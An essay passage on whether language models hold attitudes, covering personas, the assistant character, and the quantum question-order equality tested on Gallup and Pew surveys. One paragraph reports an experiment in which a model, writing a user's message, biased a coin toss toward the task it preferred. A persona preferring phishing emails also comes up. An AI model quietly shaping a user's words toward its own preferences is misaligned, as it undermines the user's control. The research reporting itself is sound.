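A model that draws on several preference orderings can look confused even when each ordering is sensible. For example, a model choosing between a zoo, a farm and a museum for a school trip might rank them zoo, farm, museum a third of the time; farm, museum, zoo another third; and museum, zoo, farm the rest. Over many conversations, it would prefer the zoo to the farm, the farm to the museum and the museum to the zoo, each by two to one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that models behave as if they drew on several orderings in this way.

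Such a model has no single ranking, but its store of rankings is still a latent state, much like Maria's mixed considerations. If the model draws one ranking per conversation, its three choices within a conversation never form a circle, and it has something like an attitude while the conversation lasts. If it draws a new ranking for every question, and its earlier choices have no influence, the three choices form a circle a third of the time (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other), and it has no such attitude.

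The last case is a model that has no stored verdict on zoos. Whenever they come up, it lists the harms and benefits, gives animal suffering the most weight and concludes that zoos are wrong. It constructs its answer every time, yet it can meet all four criteria if it treats circuses and aquariums in the same way, so an attitude can be both constructed and stable. New facts could distinguish this procedure from a stored verdict. If the user describes a zoo where no animal suffers, the procedure should give a different answer, while a stored verdict would stay the same. This stability also differs from the repetition that greedy decoding produces, because changing a single word in the question may still reverse a repeated answer.

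### Does an attitude need an inner state?

Philosophers disagree about whether the fourth criterion belongs in the definition. On a dispositional account, to hold an attitude is to be inclined to act, think and perhaps feel in the ways typical of it. Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief* that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, plus passing mental states that he explains in the same terms, and not on deep facts about the architecture of a brain or program. If attitudes work the same way, researchers don't have to examine a model's internals to find out whether it opposes zoos. An internal cause would only be evidence of how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

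In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block raised a difficulty for such views by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation. It would behave like a thoughtful person but would only be looking up its replies. No real model could store that many, but the example suggests that how a system arrives at its answers matters, as it did with the stock reply about zoos. Another problem is whether attitudes require conscious experience. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates narrow dispositional accounts, which leave experience out, from wide ones, which include it. If part of opposing zoos is feeling a pang at the sight of a pacing elephant, a model without experiences can only partly count as opposing them. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another.

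Interpretationists ask whether attributing attitudes to a system is the best way to predict it. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) uses a version by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every physical detail. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives the example of someone buying a coffee. An explanation in terms of the person's cells would be far more complicated than saying that they want coffee, and not accurate enough to justify the added complexity. By this standard, a model opposes zoos if "it opposes zoos" is a compact way to predict a wide range of its answers.

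*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an underlying belief state could predict a model's different outputs. The predictions were poor for early models and good for highly capable ones. These results are good evidence of coherence, but they have little bearing on persistence because the tests used one-off decision problems. A sceptic could also accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects to the interpretationist standard itself, arguing that it credits artificial systems with too many mental states.

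Keeling and Street discuss a case where attributing a mind to whatever we can predict from its desires seems to attribute too many. In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen, and the other player predicts the Queen's moves from what the Queen wants. But Roberta's own wishes and her idea of the Queen predict the moves equally well, and they also explain what happens when someone steps out of character, so we need not count the Queen as another mind. Keeling and Street argue that characters in chatbot conversations are different, because the network behind them has no coherent psychology of its own that could explain their behavior as Roberta's explains the Queen's.

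David Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has these if its behaviour fits the interpretation that it has beliefs and desires, whether or not it really does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that models lack the intentions their words would need to mean anything. If so, a model that answers "Yes" isn't telling anyone its opinion, but its answers may still follow a pattern that predicts its next one, which leaves room to speak of quasi-beliefs.

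### Whose attitude the answer expresses

A model may praise Straattaal when prompted to answer as a speaker of it and rate it lower when prompted to answer as an outsider. The model contradicts itself only if both answers express the attitude of the same subject. That subject could be the network, meaning the trained weights as a whole, or the assistant character, which normally answers when nobody asks for a different persona. Alternatively, each answer could express the attitude of the persona described in its prompt.

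The network is a natural place to look for a stable attitude, because the same network runs in every conversation. An experiment by Marks and colleagues gives some support for this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the model's task would be to calculate a probability with dice, and if it landed tails, the task would be to write a program to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to a task it preferred, whereas its base model typically gave each side about 50%. The assistant's preference therefore affected how the model wrote the user's message.

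But the network can also produce arguments for or against zoos in many voices, so few of its evaluations would stay the same if the context changed. Marks and colleagues point out that the assistant's traits may just carry over into other text. They also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, and it continued them as part of a data file. That looks more like a program predicting text than a subject with views of its own. The coin result is evidence against the idea that a trained model is purely a predictor, but it doesn't show that there is a separate set of attitudes behind the assistant.

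Shanahan and colleagues deny that the network has any beliefs or preferences. In their account, a model continues a text in which some character is speaking. It resembles an improviser more than an actor with a script, because it keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and every exchange changes that range. An answer about zoos shows what one such character would say. This account easily explains the Straattaal reversal. It works less well for current chat products, because it focuses on base models, and developers have since put much effort into making one character appear by default. If that character opposes zoos in nearly every conversation, calling its opposition role play doesn't change what users should expect. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), a later statement of the role-play view, accepts that role play differs little from authentic belief in some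 narrow settings, but does not extend this to needs and desires. An attitude towards zoos may have as much in common with a desire as with a belief.

Marks and colleagues suggest that a network learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that further training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the product behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports results that fit this picture. After training on stories, the assistant picked up the characters' quirks, such as mentioning bees when told not to do something. It picked up most from characters who were helpful and polite like itself, but when a system prompt made it sarcastic, sarcastic characters influenced it more. An assistant could pick up a view of zoos from fiction in the same way, long before anyone asks about them.

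Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, define personas as stable profiles of dispositions that are recognisable across contexts, and count the helpful assistant as one. They also cite work in which an internal signal of how much a model likes a task changed with the current persona, and indicated a preference for phishing emails when that persona was "evil". Personas can therefore share an internal mechanism and still have opposite attitudes.

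Treating the assistant as the one that holds attitudes is difficult because training may leave its character unfinished. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum post, says that the major companies other than Anthropic make almost no effort to give it a consistent personality. If a novel never settles whether its hero approves of zoos, there is no hidden fact for a reader to discover. Likewise, an assistant could have a firm attitude towards honesty, which developers train deliberately, and none towards zoos until someone asks. Its character may also vary somewhat between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the assistant's internal representation in other languages with the English one. The similarity was 0.92 for languages with plentiful training text and 0.71 for those with little, where 1 would mean that the two pointed in exactly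 the same direction. Researchers who test only in English therefore can't assume that the assistant's opinions are the same in other languages, though this result doesn't show that they differ.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers ties the subject that would hold an attitude to a single conversation. Jonathan Birch replies that no such subject lasts that long, since different data centres may handle successive messages and only the transcript connects them. Keeling and Street answer that a character belongs to the conversation, so it can survive a change of hardware, as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives when a new man takes over the role. Beckmann and Butlin add that the network's stored calculations carry much more from one word to the next than the transcript does. If the conversation is the right unit, an attitude only has to last until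 the conversation ends to count as stable. Asking about zoos in a hundred fresh conversations would then be closer to polling a hundred similar respondents than to questioning one respondent a hundred times.

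## The QQ equality: what it says and how people's answers fit it

Question order often changes people's answers, but most theories of constructed attitudes don't predict by how much. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, proposed a theory that makes an exact numerical prediction for pairs of yes/no questions. They named the prediction the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". A pollster can test it by asking half of a sample the two questions in one order and the other half in reverse.

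The theory borrows the rules physicists use to calculate probabilities in quantum mechanics, because these rules suit measurements whose results depend on their order. It does not assume that quantum physics plays a role in the brain. According to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014), Wang said that such behaviour could arise even if the brain's circuits obey only classical physics. The mathematics can therefore describe answers from any source, and Kang later tested the equality on a language model.

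### A belief as an arrow

Wang and Busemeyer illustrate their model with invented numbers for two questions, whether Bill Clinton is honest and whether Al Gore is. In ordinary probability theory, an event is a set of possibilities, so "Clinton is honest and Gore is honest" is the overlap of two sets, which is the same whichever set comes first. Wang and Busemeyer replace the sets with directions in space.

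The quantum model represents a person's belief as a unit vector, an arrow of length one. The space can have any number of dimensions, but two are enough for the illustration.

Each answer is a subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the arrow's starting point. In the illustration, "yes" to Clinton is a horizontal line and "no" is a vertical one. The two lines are at right angles because nobody can give both answers at once. The Gore question has its own pair of perpendicular lines, turned 45 degrees from the Clinton pair.

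The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's subspace. A projection onto a line is like the shadow the arrow would cast if light fell at right angles to the line. The arrow's shadow has length 0.837 on Clinton's "yes" line and 0.548 on the "no" line, so the probabilities of the two answers are 0.70 and 0.30, which add up to one by Pythagoras's theorem. The same arrow lies much closer to Gore's "yes" line, where its shadow has length 0.979, so the probability of calling Gore honest is 0.96.

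Once the person has answered, the belief becomes the projection, stretched back to length one (the normalised projection). Someone who has just called Clinton honest has an arrow that lies along Clinton's "yes" line. That line is 45 degrees from Gore's "yes" line, so the probability of now calling Gore honest is 0.50. The probability is also 0.50 after calling Clinton dishonest, so Gore's rating falls from 96% to 50% when the Clinton question comes first. Clinton's likewise falls from 70% to 50% when the Gore question comes first.

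If the pollster immediately repeats the Clinton question, the arrow is already on one of Clinton's lines, so the person is certain to give the same answer. If the pollster asks the Gore question in between, the arrow moves, and the person will repeat the original answer only half the time. Busemeyer and Wang tested this prediction in their experiment with repeated questions. But people can remember what they said a minute ago. In *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025) accept that the projection rule cannot account for both order effects and this kind of memory. They develop more general rules that can retain earlier answers.

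Order matters in this model only when the two questions are incompatible, which means that projecting onto one answer and then the other gives a different result from projecting in the reverse order. Two questions are compatible if the person has a separate direction for every combination of answers, which for Clinton and Gore would take at least four dimensions instead of two. Wang and Busemeyer suggest that people form this joint representation for questions they have often considered together, and construct their answers on the spot for unfamiliar pairs. As evidence, their 2015 paper, *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, cites two field experiments from the 1988 and 1992 American presidential campaigns, in which order effects on opinions about issues shrank as the election approached. This fits their suggestion, but so would the simpler explanation that voters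 had firmer opinions by then.

### The equality and its proof

Call the questions A and B. Let p(Ay,Bn) be the probability that a person first answers "yes" to A and then "no" to B, p(Bn,Ay) the probability of the same two answers when B comes first, and so on. The QQ equality is

p(Ay,Bn) + p(An,By) = p(By,An) + p(Bn,Ay).

The left side is the probability that the two answers differ (the mismatch probability) when A comes first, and the right side is the same probability when B comes first. The difference between them is *q*, so the equality predicts that *q* is zero. Since the probabilities of the four answer combinations add up to one in each order, the equality also means that two matching answers are equally likely in both orders. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) and *The Quantum Question Equality* both use this second form.

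A two-dimensional example shows why the equality holds. Suppose the "yes" lines for A and B are 30 degrees apart, so the "no" lines are too. After the first answer, the arrow lies along one of the lines for that question, so the second answer matches the first with probability 0.75, whichever question came first and whatever the first answer was. The mismatch probability is therefore 0.25 in both orders, wherever the arrow started.

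With more dimensions, the match between the two answers can depend on the starting arrow, so we need a general proof. Let A now stand for the operation that projects an arrow onto the "yes" subspace for question A, and let B stand for the corresponding operation for question B. Let 1 stand for the operation that leaves an arrow unchanged. Then 1 − A projects onto the "no" subspace for question A. Projecting twice onto the same subspace has the same effect as projecting once, so AA = A.

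If the starting arrow is S, a "yes" to A followed by a "no" to B turns it into (1 − B)AS, and the probability of this sequence is the squared length of the result. The squared length of an arrow is its inner product with itself, which is the sum of the squares of its coordinates when these are real numbers. Projections can move from one side of an inner product to the other, so this probability equals the inner product of S with A(1 − B)AS. In the same way, the probability of "no" to A followed by "yes" to B is the inner product of S with (1 − A)B(1 − A)S. The mismatch probability depends on the sum of the two operations:

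A(1 − B)A + (1 − A)B(1 − A)
= (A − ABA) + (B − AB − BA + ABA)
= A + B − AB − BA.

Swapping A and B in the last line gives B + A − BA − AB, which is the same sum. The mismatch probability is therefore the same in both orders, for every starting arrow and any number of dimensions. The term ABA, which would become BAB in the other order, cancels when the probabilities of the separate sequences are added. Those separate probabilities still contain it, so they can differ between the two orders.

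A poll averages over many people, who may have different arrows and even different subspaces for the same answer. Kang proves that averaging preserves the equality if the mix of people is the same in both orders. Pollsters achieve this, apart from sampling error, by randomly assigning people to the two orders.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't require the equality to hold, because the two sides come from different experiments. The invented language model from earlier answered "Yes" with probability 0.80 when asked first whether animals have a right to live free. It then called zoos wrong with probability 0.95 after a "Yes" and 0.45 after a "No". The mismatch probability in this order is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.13. When the zoo question came first, the model called zoos wrong with probability 0.73. If it then says that animals have a right to live free with probability 0.95 after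 a "Yes" and 0.65 after a "No", the mismatch probability is 0.73 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.65 = 0.21. The equality therefore fails by eight percentage points. It would hold if the 0.65 were about 0.35.

The equality is an unusually strict test by the standards of psychology because it contains no adjustable numbers that researchers could choose to make the theory fit, and because Wang and Busemeyer derived it from the theory instead of from survey results. If answers violate it, no model based only on such projections can describe them, as *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) points out. Other models that use quantum mathematics could still describe those answers, because models with noisier kinds of measurement can violate the equality. Satisfying the equality doesn't establish the projection model either, since some models built on ordinary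 probability also satisfy it, including those in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*.

The model is much less specific about the direction of an order effect. Wang and Busemeyer derive a similarity index, which measures how closely the projections onto the two "yes" answers align. Together with the other answer probabilities, it determines whether each question gets more or fewer "yes" answers when it comes second. But researchers have to estimate the index from the same poll whose order effects they want to explain. With only two questions, the equality is the part of the theory they can test without fitting any parameters.

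### The Clinton–Gore poll

The 1997 Gallup poll put both questions to about 1,000 Americans, and a random half heard the Clinton question first. Wang and Busemeyer give the full breakdown of the answers:

| Answers | Clinton question first (447 people) | Gore question first (432 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both honest | .4899 | .5625 |
| Clinton honest, Gore not | .0447 | .0255 |
| Gore honest, Clinton not | .1767 | .1991 |
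| Neither honest | .2886 | .2130 |
| Mismatch probability (the two middle rows added) | .2214 | .2246 |

The order of the questions clearly affected the answers. Clinton was called honest by 53.5% of people when the question about him came first and 58.8% when it came second. For Gore, the share was 76.2% when his question came first and 66.7% when it came second. But the share of people who gave different answers about the two men barely changed, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. When the Gore question came first, about seven percentage points more people called both men honest and about eight points fewer called neither honest. The shares who called only Clinton or only Gore honest each changed by about two points, in opposite directions, so the changes almost cancelled out.

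Other accounts of this poll usually give Clinton 50% when first and 57% when second, and Gore 68% and 60%. Those are percentages of everyone interviewed, including people who gave neither a "yes" nor a "no". The table leaves those people out because a mismatch is only defined for someone who answered both questions, and the smaller totals make all four percentages higher. It keeps 447 of the 509 people who heard the Clinton question first and 432 of the 494 who heard the Gore question first. Each group loses 62 people, about 12%, so the exclusion probably does little to distort the comparison between the two orders.

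In this poll, *q* is −0.003, or −0.3 percentage points. This is very close to zero, partly by luck. With samples of this size, the typical random error in *q* is about 2.8 points, so even if the equality holds exactly, *q* would fall this close to zero in only about 9% of such polls. If the true value of *q* were three or four points, a single poll like this one would probably fail to detect it.

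The same table rules out the two-dimensional version of the model. In two dimensions, the probability of calling Gore honest after calling Clinton honest has to equal the probability of calling Clinton honest after calling Gore honest. In the poll, these were 92% (.4899/.5347) and 74% (.5625/.7616). Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, examined additional predictions of this kind, which hold when each answer is a single line. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2015), in *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements*, report that the Clinton–Gore answers strongly violate further equalities derived from a simple quantum model. Wang and Busemeyer use two dimensions only as an illustration, and their general model allows answers to be planes or larger subspaces.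 These results therefore don't rule out the general model, but it makes fewer predictions than the version with lines.

### Seventy national surveys and two experiments

Wang and Busemeyer first tested the equality on four Gallup polls and two laboratory experiments of their own. The Gallup polls came from a review by David Moore, who chose them to illustrate different kinds of order effect. In one kind, the ratings of two people move closer together when each person is asked about second, as with Clinton and Gore. In others, the ratings move apart, both rise, or both fall.

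| Questions | People | Order effects, in percentage points | Mismatch probability in each order | *q* | *z* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton and Gore: honest? | 879 | +5.3, −9.5 | .221, .225 | −.003 | −0.11 |
| Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole: honest? | 814 | −6.8, +2.7 | .403, .406 | −.003 | −0.09 |
| Do many white people dislike black people, and the reverse? | 945 | +12.3, +9.9 | .179, .198 | −.019 | −0.74 |
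| Pete Rose and Joe Jackson: eligible for the Hall of Fame? | 968 | −12.3, −12.7 | .342, .190 | +.151 | 5.30 |
| Laboratory repeat of the questions about racial dislike | 224 | +22.7, +15.4 | .353, .278 | +.076 | 1.22 |
| Laboratory: affirmative action for racial minorities and for women? | 224 | +6.9, −5.4 | .203, .160 | +.043 | 0.83 |

The order effects are the changes in the share answering "yes" when a question comes second instead of first. The *z* value is *q* divided by its typical random error, and values beyond 1.96 in either direction are significant at the usual threshold. Only in the Rose–Jackson poll does *q* differ significantly from zero. The two laboratory experiments are weak evidence because each had only 224 people. This makes the margin of error on *q* more than ten percentage points, so a moderately large violation could have gone undetected.

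Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) then ran a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. They analysed 72 data sets, from 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 participants each and two laboratory experiments. According to Inside Science, the surveys were the Clinton–Gore poll, three other Gallup polls and 66 Pew Research Center surveys from 2001 to 2011. Wang and colleagues found strong support for the equality, and Inside Science reports that it held in every case where the two questions were asked back to back.

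The equality holds automatically when question order has no effect, so surveys without order effects would not test it. Costello and Watts (2017) note in *Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning* that most of the 72 data sets had statistically significant order effects. To measure the size of these effects, Wang and colleagues added up the changes in the two matching combinations of answers, did the same for the two mixed combinations, and took the larger total. For Clinton and Gore this gives 14.8 percentage points, nearly 50 times the size of *q*.

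For each of the 70 surveys, Busemeyer and Wang (2015) plot how much the probability of answering "yes" to A and "no" to B changes between the question orders against the change in the probability of answering "no" to A and "yes" to B. The equality requires the two changes to add up to zero. For Clinton and Gore they nearly do, at +1.9 and −2.2 percentage points. If they did so exactly in every survey, all 70 points would lie on a line through the origin with a slope of −1. The points lie close to this line, and the correlation between the two changes is −.82.

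Sampling error would keep the correlation from reaching −1 even if the equality were exactly true. It could also produce a slight negative correlation without any order effects, because each person can give only one combination of answers, but it would not produce one near −.82. A strong correlation doesn't establish that the changes cancel. If the second change were always half the size of the first and in the opposite direction, the correlation would be −1 but the equality would be false. The position of the points relative to the predicted line and the tests of *q* in the separate surveys are therefore better evidence than the correlation.

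### The Rose–Jackson exception

In July 1999, Gallup asked whether two banned baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the sport's Hall of Fame. Support for each player was more than 12 points lower when the question about him came second. The mismatch probability was .342 when the Rose question came first and .190 when the Jackson question came first. Most of the difference came from people who would admit Rose but not Jackson. They made up 32% of the sample when the Rose question came first and 12% when it came second. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since *q* was .151 (*z* = 5.3). Wang and Busemeyer also fitted the answers with *q* held at zero, and the fit was significantly worse than without that restriction (χ² = 28.57, where 3.84 is the usual threshold).

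Wang and Busemeyer explain the failure by how Gallup asked the questions. Many respondents knew little about the players, so the interviewer introduced each question with some background on the player. Respondents heard that Rose was ineligible because of charges that he had gambled on baseball games, and that Jackson was ineligible because of charges that he had taken money from gamblers to help fix the 1919 World Series. The proof of the equality assumes that both groups start from the same belief state and that only answering the first question changes it before the second. In this poll, the two groups heard different information before their first answer and received more information before their second.

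Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi disagree, arguing that the background can be counted as part of each question. The poll would then be two long questions, one about Rose and one about Jackson, asked in both orders, and the equality should still hold. Wang and Busemeyer can answer that hearing a new fact changes a belief differently from answering a question, so the background and the question don't combine into a single projection. But this reply needs a rule for deciding where a question begins. Almost every survey question conveys some information, so without such a rule, a defender of the model could use the same excuse whenever the equality failed.

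Wang and Busemeyer write that their model predicts this failure, but it predicts only that the equality need not hold, not the size or direction of *q*. The poll was 14 years old when their article appeared, and Moore had published its order effects in 2002, so the prediction came after the result was known. A new experiment could test the explanation directly by running the original poll alongside a version that gives everyone the background on both players before either question. If the background caused the failure, *q* should fall to about zero in the second version.

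### An answer that need not exist before the question

On a simple retrieval account, 70% of people already think Clinton is honest, 30% already think he is not, and the poll records their opinions. In the projection model, a single person's arrow may instead lie between the "yes" and "no" lines, with a 70% probability of ending up on "yes" when someone asks. Before that, the person has no answer for the pollster to discover. Physicists call this kind of state a superposition.

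The Clinton question alone cannot distinguish these two possibilities, but adding the Gore question can. If everyone starts with the arrow from Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, 70% call Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 96% call Gore honest when asked about him first. If instead 70% of people start with arrows on Clinton's "yes" line and 30% on his "no" line, 70% still call Clinton honest, but only 50% call Gore honest, even when asked about him first. Asking everyone in the first group about Clinton turns it into the second group. In the model, the order effect therefore comes from answering, because people have no definite opinion of Clinton until they give one.

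Busemeyer and colleagues contrast the projection model with the usual Bayesian account, in which people revise their beliefs when they receive new information. In their example, a client asks Anita, an investor, what she expects the government to do about a tax bill. Making a prediction gives Anita no new information about the bill, so a Bayesian model leaves her beliefs unchanged. In the projection model, her prediction can change her beliefs by settling something she had left open. If the client then asks an incompatible question, Anita answers it from the changed state.

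This is a mathematical version of the creation account, in which answering produces an evaluation that then influences later answers. Wang and Busemeyer (2015) say that measuring an attitude creates something as well as recording it, and that people construct attitudes when they need them instead of storing them ready-made in memory. For incompatible questions, the model also limits how much a person can be certain of at once. In the two-dimensional illustration, someone who has just become certain about Clinton must be uncertain about Gore.

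In Wang and Busemeyer's model, however, the arrow exists before the first question and fixes the probability of every answer to both questions, so it is a latent state in the sense used here. Someone whose arrow lies close to Gore's "yes" line has a strong tendency to call Gore honest, even though that judgment doesn't exist until the pollster asks.

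## Why satisfying the QQ equality does not show that attitudes are constructed

The survey results can look like proof that people have no answer until a pollster asks for one. The argument runs as follows:

1. If people had fixed answers that asking did not disturb, the order of the questions would make no difference.
2. The order does make a difference.
3. The differences satisfy the QQ equality, as the projection model predicts, and in that model asking creates the answers.
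4. Therefore, asking creates people's answers.

The first premise is true. If Maria has settled views on zoos and circuses and reports both regardless of what else the pollster has asked, she will give the same two answers in either order. The second is also true, since most of the 72 data sets that Wang and colleagues analysed have significant order effects. But these premises only show that people's answers are not fixed or that asking disturbs them. Maria could have a settled view of circuses and still soften it because she has just condemned zoos and doesn't want to sound extreme.

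Constructed attitudes also don't have to produce order effects. A language model that constructs its views of zoos and circuses each time it is asked, without using the rest of the conversation, will show no order effect.

The argument therefore depends on the third premise. The equality would be strong evidence for the projection model if accounts in which people already have their answers could satisfy it only by chance or not at all.

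### People with firm opinions who sometimes repeat themselves

Suppose everyone in a population has a firm opinion on questions A and B. Half would say "yes" to A, 70% would say "yes" to B, and the two opinions are unrelated. People always report their opinion on whichever question is asked first. On the second, they repeat their first answer with probability *r* = 0.4, perhaps to seem consistent, and otherwise report their opinion.

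When B comes second, the share who say "yes" to it is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.62. When A comes second, the share is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.58. The two rates are 20 points apart when each question comes first but only 4 points apart when each comes second, much as Clinton's and Gore's ratings moved closer together.

| Answers | A first | B first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | .41 | .49 |
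| Yes to A, no to B | .09 | .09 |
| No to A, yes to B | .21 | .21 |
| No to both | .29 | .21 |
| Mismatch probability | .30 | .30 |

The mismatch probability is the same in both orders because repeating an answer matters only for people whose two opinions differ, who make up half the population (0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.70). Whichever question comes first, 40% of these people repeat their first answer, so their answers match. The other 60%, or 30% of the population, give different answers.

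This repetition model uses only ordinary probability. Kang proves that it satisfies the equality for any value of *r* below one and any pair of first-position rates (the shares who say "yes" to each question when it comes first).

The table would be the same if nobody had an opinion. Each person could answer A by tossing a fair coin and B by tossing one that lands on "yes" 70% of the time, except that on the second question they repeat their first answer with probability 0.4 instead of tossing. The equality holds for both populations, so a pollster can't use it to tell which one they interviewed.

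### When repetition breaks the equality

People may repeat a "yes" more readily than a "no", or repeat themselves more after one question than after the other. Kang finds that the equality then holds across a whole range of first-position rates, rather than only for particular pairs, only if people repeat a "yes" to A as often as a "no" to B, and a "no" to A as often as a "yes" to B. For example, someone inclined to say "yes" to A and "no" to B will give matching answers if they repeat their first answer, which is "yes" when A comes first and "no" when B does. The equality requires matching answers to be equally common in both orders, so these two kinds of repetition have to be equally common.

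If people repeat "yes" with probability *r*(yes) and "no" with probability *r*(no) in both orders, then

*q* = (*r*(no) − *r*(yes)) × (A's first-position rate − B's first-position rate).

If the rates are 0.50 and 0.70, and people repeat 60% of their "yes" answers but 20% of their "no" answers, *q* is 0.08. If, at the same rates, they instead repeat either answer with probability 0.4 when A comes first and 0.2 when B comes first, *q* is −0.10. A large enough survey could easily detect violations of this size.

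Averaging preserves the equality when the mix of people is the same in both orders, so a population that satisfies it could include people whose answers never change, people who repeat themselves and people who fit the projection model. If the mix depends on the order, the equality can fail even though it holds within every group. Suppose some people give different answers to A and B 30% of the time and others do so 50% of the time, whichever question comes first. If only the first group hears A first and only the second hears B first, *q* is −0.20.

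A poll can satisfy the equality even when the groups within it don't, because violations in opposite directions can cancel out. If half the population repeats "yes" more readily, with a *q* of 0.08, and the other half repeats "no" more readily, with a *q* of −0.08, the poll's overall *q* is 0. Kang therefore recommends reporting results for each component of a mixture as well as the total.

### The reply from survey data

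Wang and colleagues argued against the repetition explanation by testing another of its predictions. In the example, the share who say "yes" to both questions is 8 points higher when B comes first, which is *r* times the 20-point gap between the first-position rates. So if people in different surveys repeat themselves about equally often, order effects should be larger where the gap is larger. According to Kang, Wang and colleagues tested this in the supplement to their 2014 paper, for a repeat-choice model constrained to satisfy the equality, and found a correlation of only .04 between the order effects and the gaps.

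The Clinton–Gore poll happens to fit the prediction well. The first-position rates were 22.7 points apart, so an *r* of about one third would explain the shifts of seven to eight points in the share who called both men honest and the share who called neither honest. But Gallup's poll about racial dislike does not fit, because both rates rose in second position, whereas in the simple repetition model one rate rises by exactly as much as the other falls.

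Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) defend explanations of this kind in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*. They describe repeat-choice models that fit the surveys about as well as the quantum model. Some of these models satisfy the equality without adjusting any parameters, and the others are very likely to satisfy it. They also object to Wang and colleagues pooling answers, which treats all respondents as alike. For some of the alternative models, this assumption leads researchers to reject a correct model fairly often.

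Pooling could hide the link between order effects and the gap between the two questions' first-position rates. Suppose half the population has first-position rates of 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B and repeats its first answer on the second question half the time, while the other half has rates of 0.8 and 0.4 and never repeats an answer this way. Overall, both first-position rates are 0.50, so a researcher who treats everyone as alike would expect no order effect. But A rises to 0.60 in second position and B falls to 0.40.

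Such a mixture can't explain why both rates rose in the poll about racial dislike, because every group in it still moves the two rates in opposite directions. Both rates can rise if people have a stronger tendency to repeat one of the answers. Suppose 45% answer "many" to whichever question comes first. People then repeat "many" with probability 0.84 and "few" with probability 0.40, and otherwise answer the second question as they would have if it had come first. Both rates rise to 56% in second position, and the mismatch probability is .19 in both orders, close to the .18 and .20 in the poll. But the equality holds here only because the two first-position rates are the same. The projection model requires it whether or not they are, which is an advantage over this version of repetition.

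### Noisy memory and Bayesian updating

Costello and Watts start from a different idea. In their model, people judge how probable something is by sampling items from memory and counting how many fit, with a small chance *d* of miscounting each item. Answering a question primes the counted items, so they are more likely to come up again in the next sample. If the questions are positively related, a "yes" to the first makes a "yes" to the second more likely by some amount *k*, and a "no" makes it less likely by the same amount. (The size of *k* depends on *d*, on the strength of the priming and on how closely the questions are related.)

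Priming lowers the mismatch probability by *k* whichever question comes first, so the QQ equality holds. For example, if the first-position rates are 0.50 for A and 0.70 for B, and *k* is 0.10, A's rate rises to 0.54 in second position, B's stays at 0.70, and the mismatch probability is 0.40 in both orders.

However, the noise model has trouble explaining the Clinton–Gore poll. If two questions are positively related and most people say "yes" to each when it comes first, the model predicts that both "yes" rates will rise when the questions come second, but Gore's fell. Costello and Watts make a stronger case for the model with experiments in which people estimated probabilities. On average, people's estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B" added up to 0.26 more than their estimate for A, although the sum should equal that estimate. The corresponding excess for B was 0.23. The noise model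 predicts an excess in both cases, while the quantum model predicts that at least one of them is zero. But these results concern how people estimate probabilities, which may differ from how they answer a pollster's question about honesty.

In *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates*, Moreira and de Barros (2021) dispute the usual Bayesian assumption that people learn nothing from answering a question. They argue that someone who has never thought about a question learns something by reflecting on it, and they treat each answer as a small experiment that people run on themselves.

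Say that Alice, without having examined her beliefs, gives a "yes" to A a probability of 0.70 and a "yes" to B a probability of 0.50, and a "yes" to both a probability of 0.45. Reflecting on A strengthens her leaning towards "yes". In their model, the probability that she then says "yes" to B is

(0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.05) / (0.70² + 0.30²) = 0.57.

If Alice thought the questions were unrelated, the figure would stay at 0.50. Her beliefs exist before anyone asks and shape both answers, so they are a latent state. But Moreira and de Barros say their model doesn't necessarily satisfy the QQ equality. The model shows that order effects are compatible with beliefs people already hold, but it doesn't explain the regularity in the surveys.

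### The Grand Reciprocity equations

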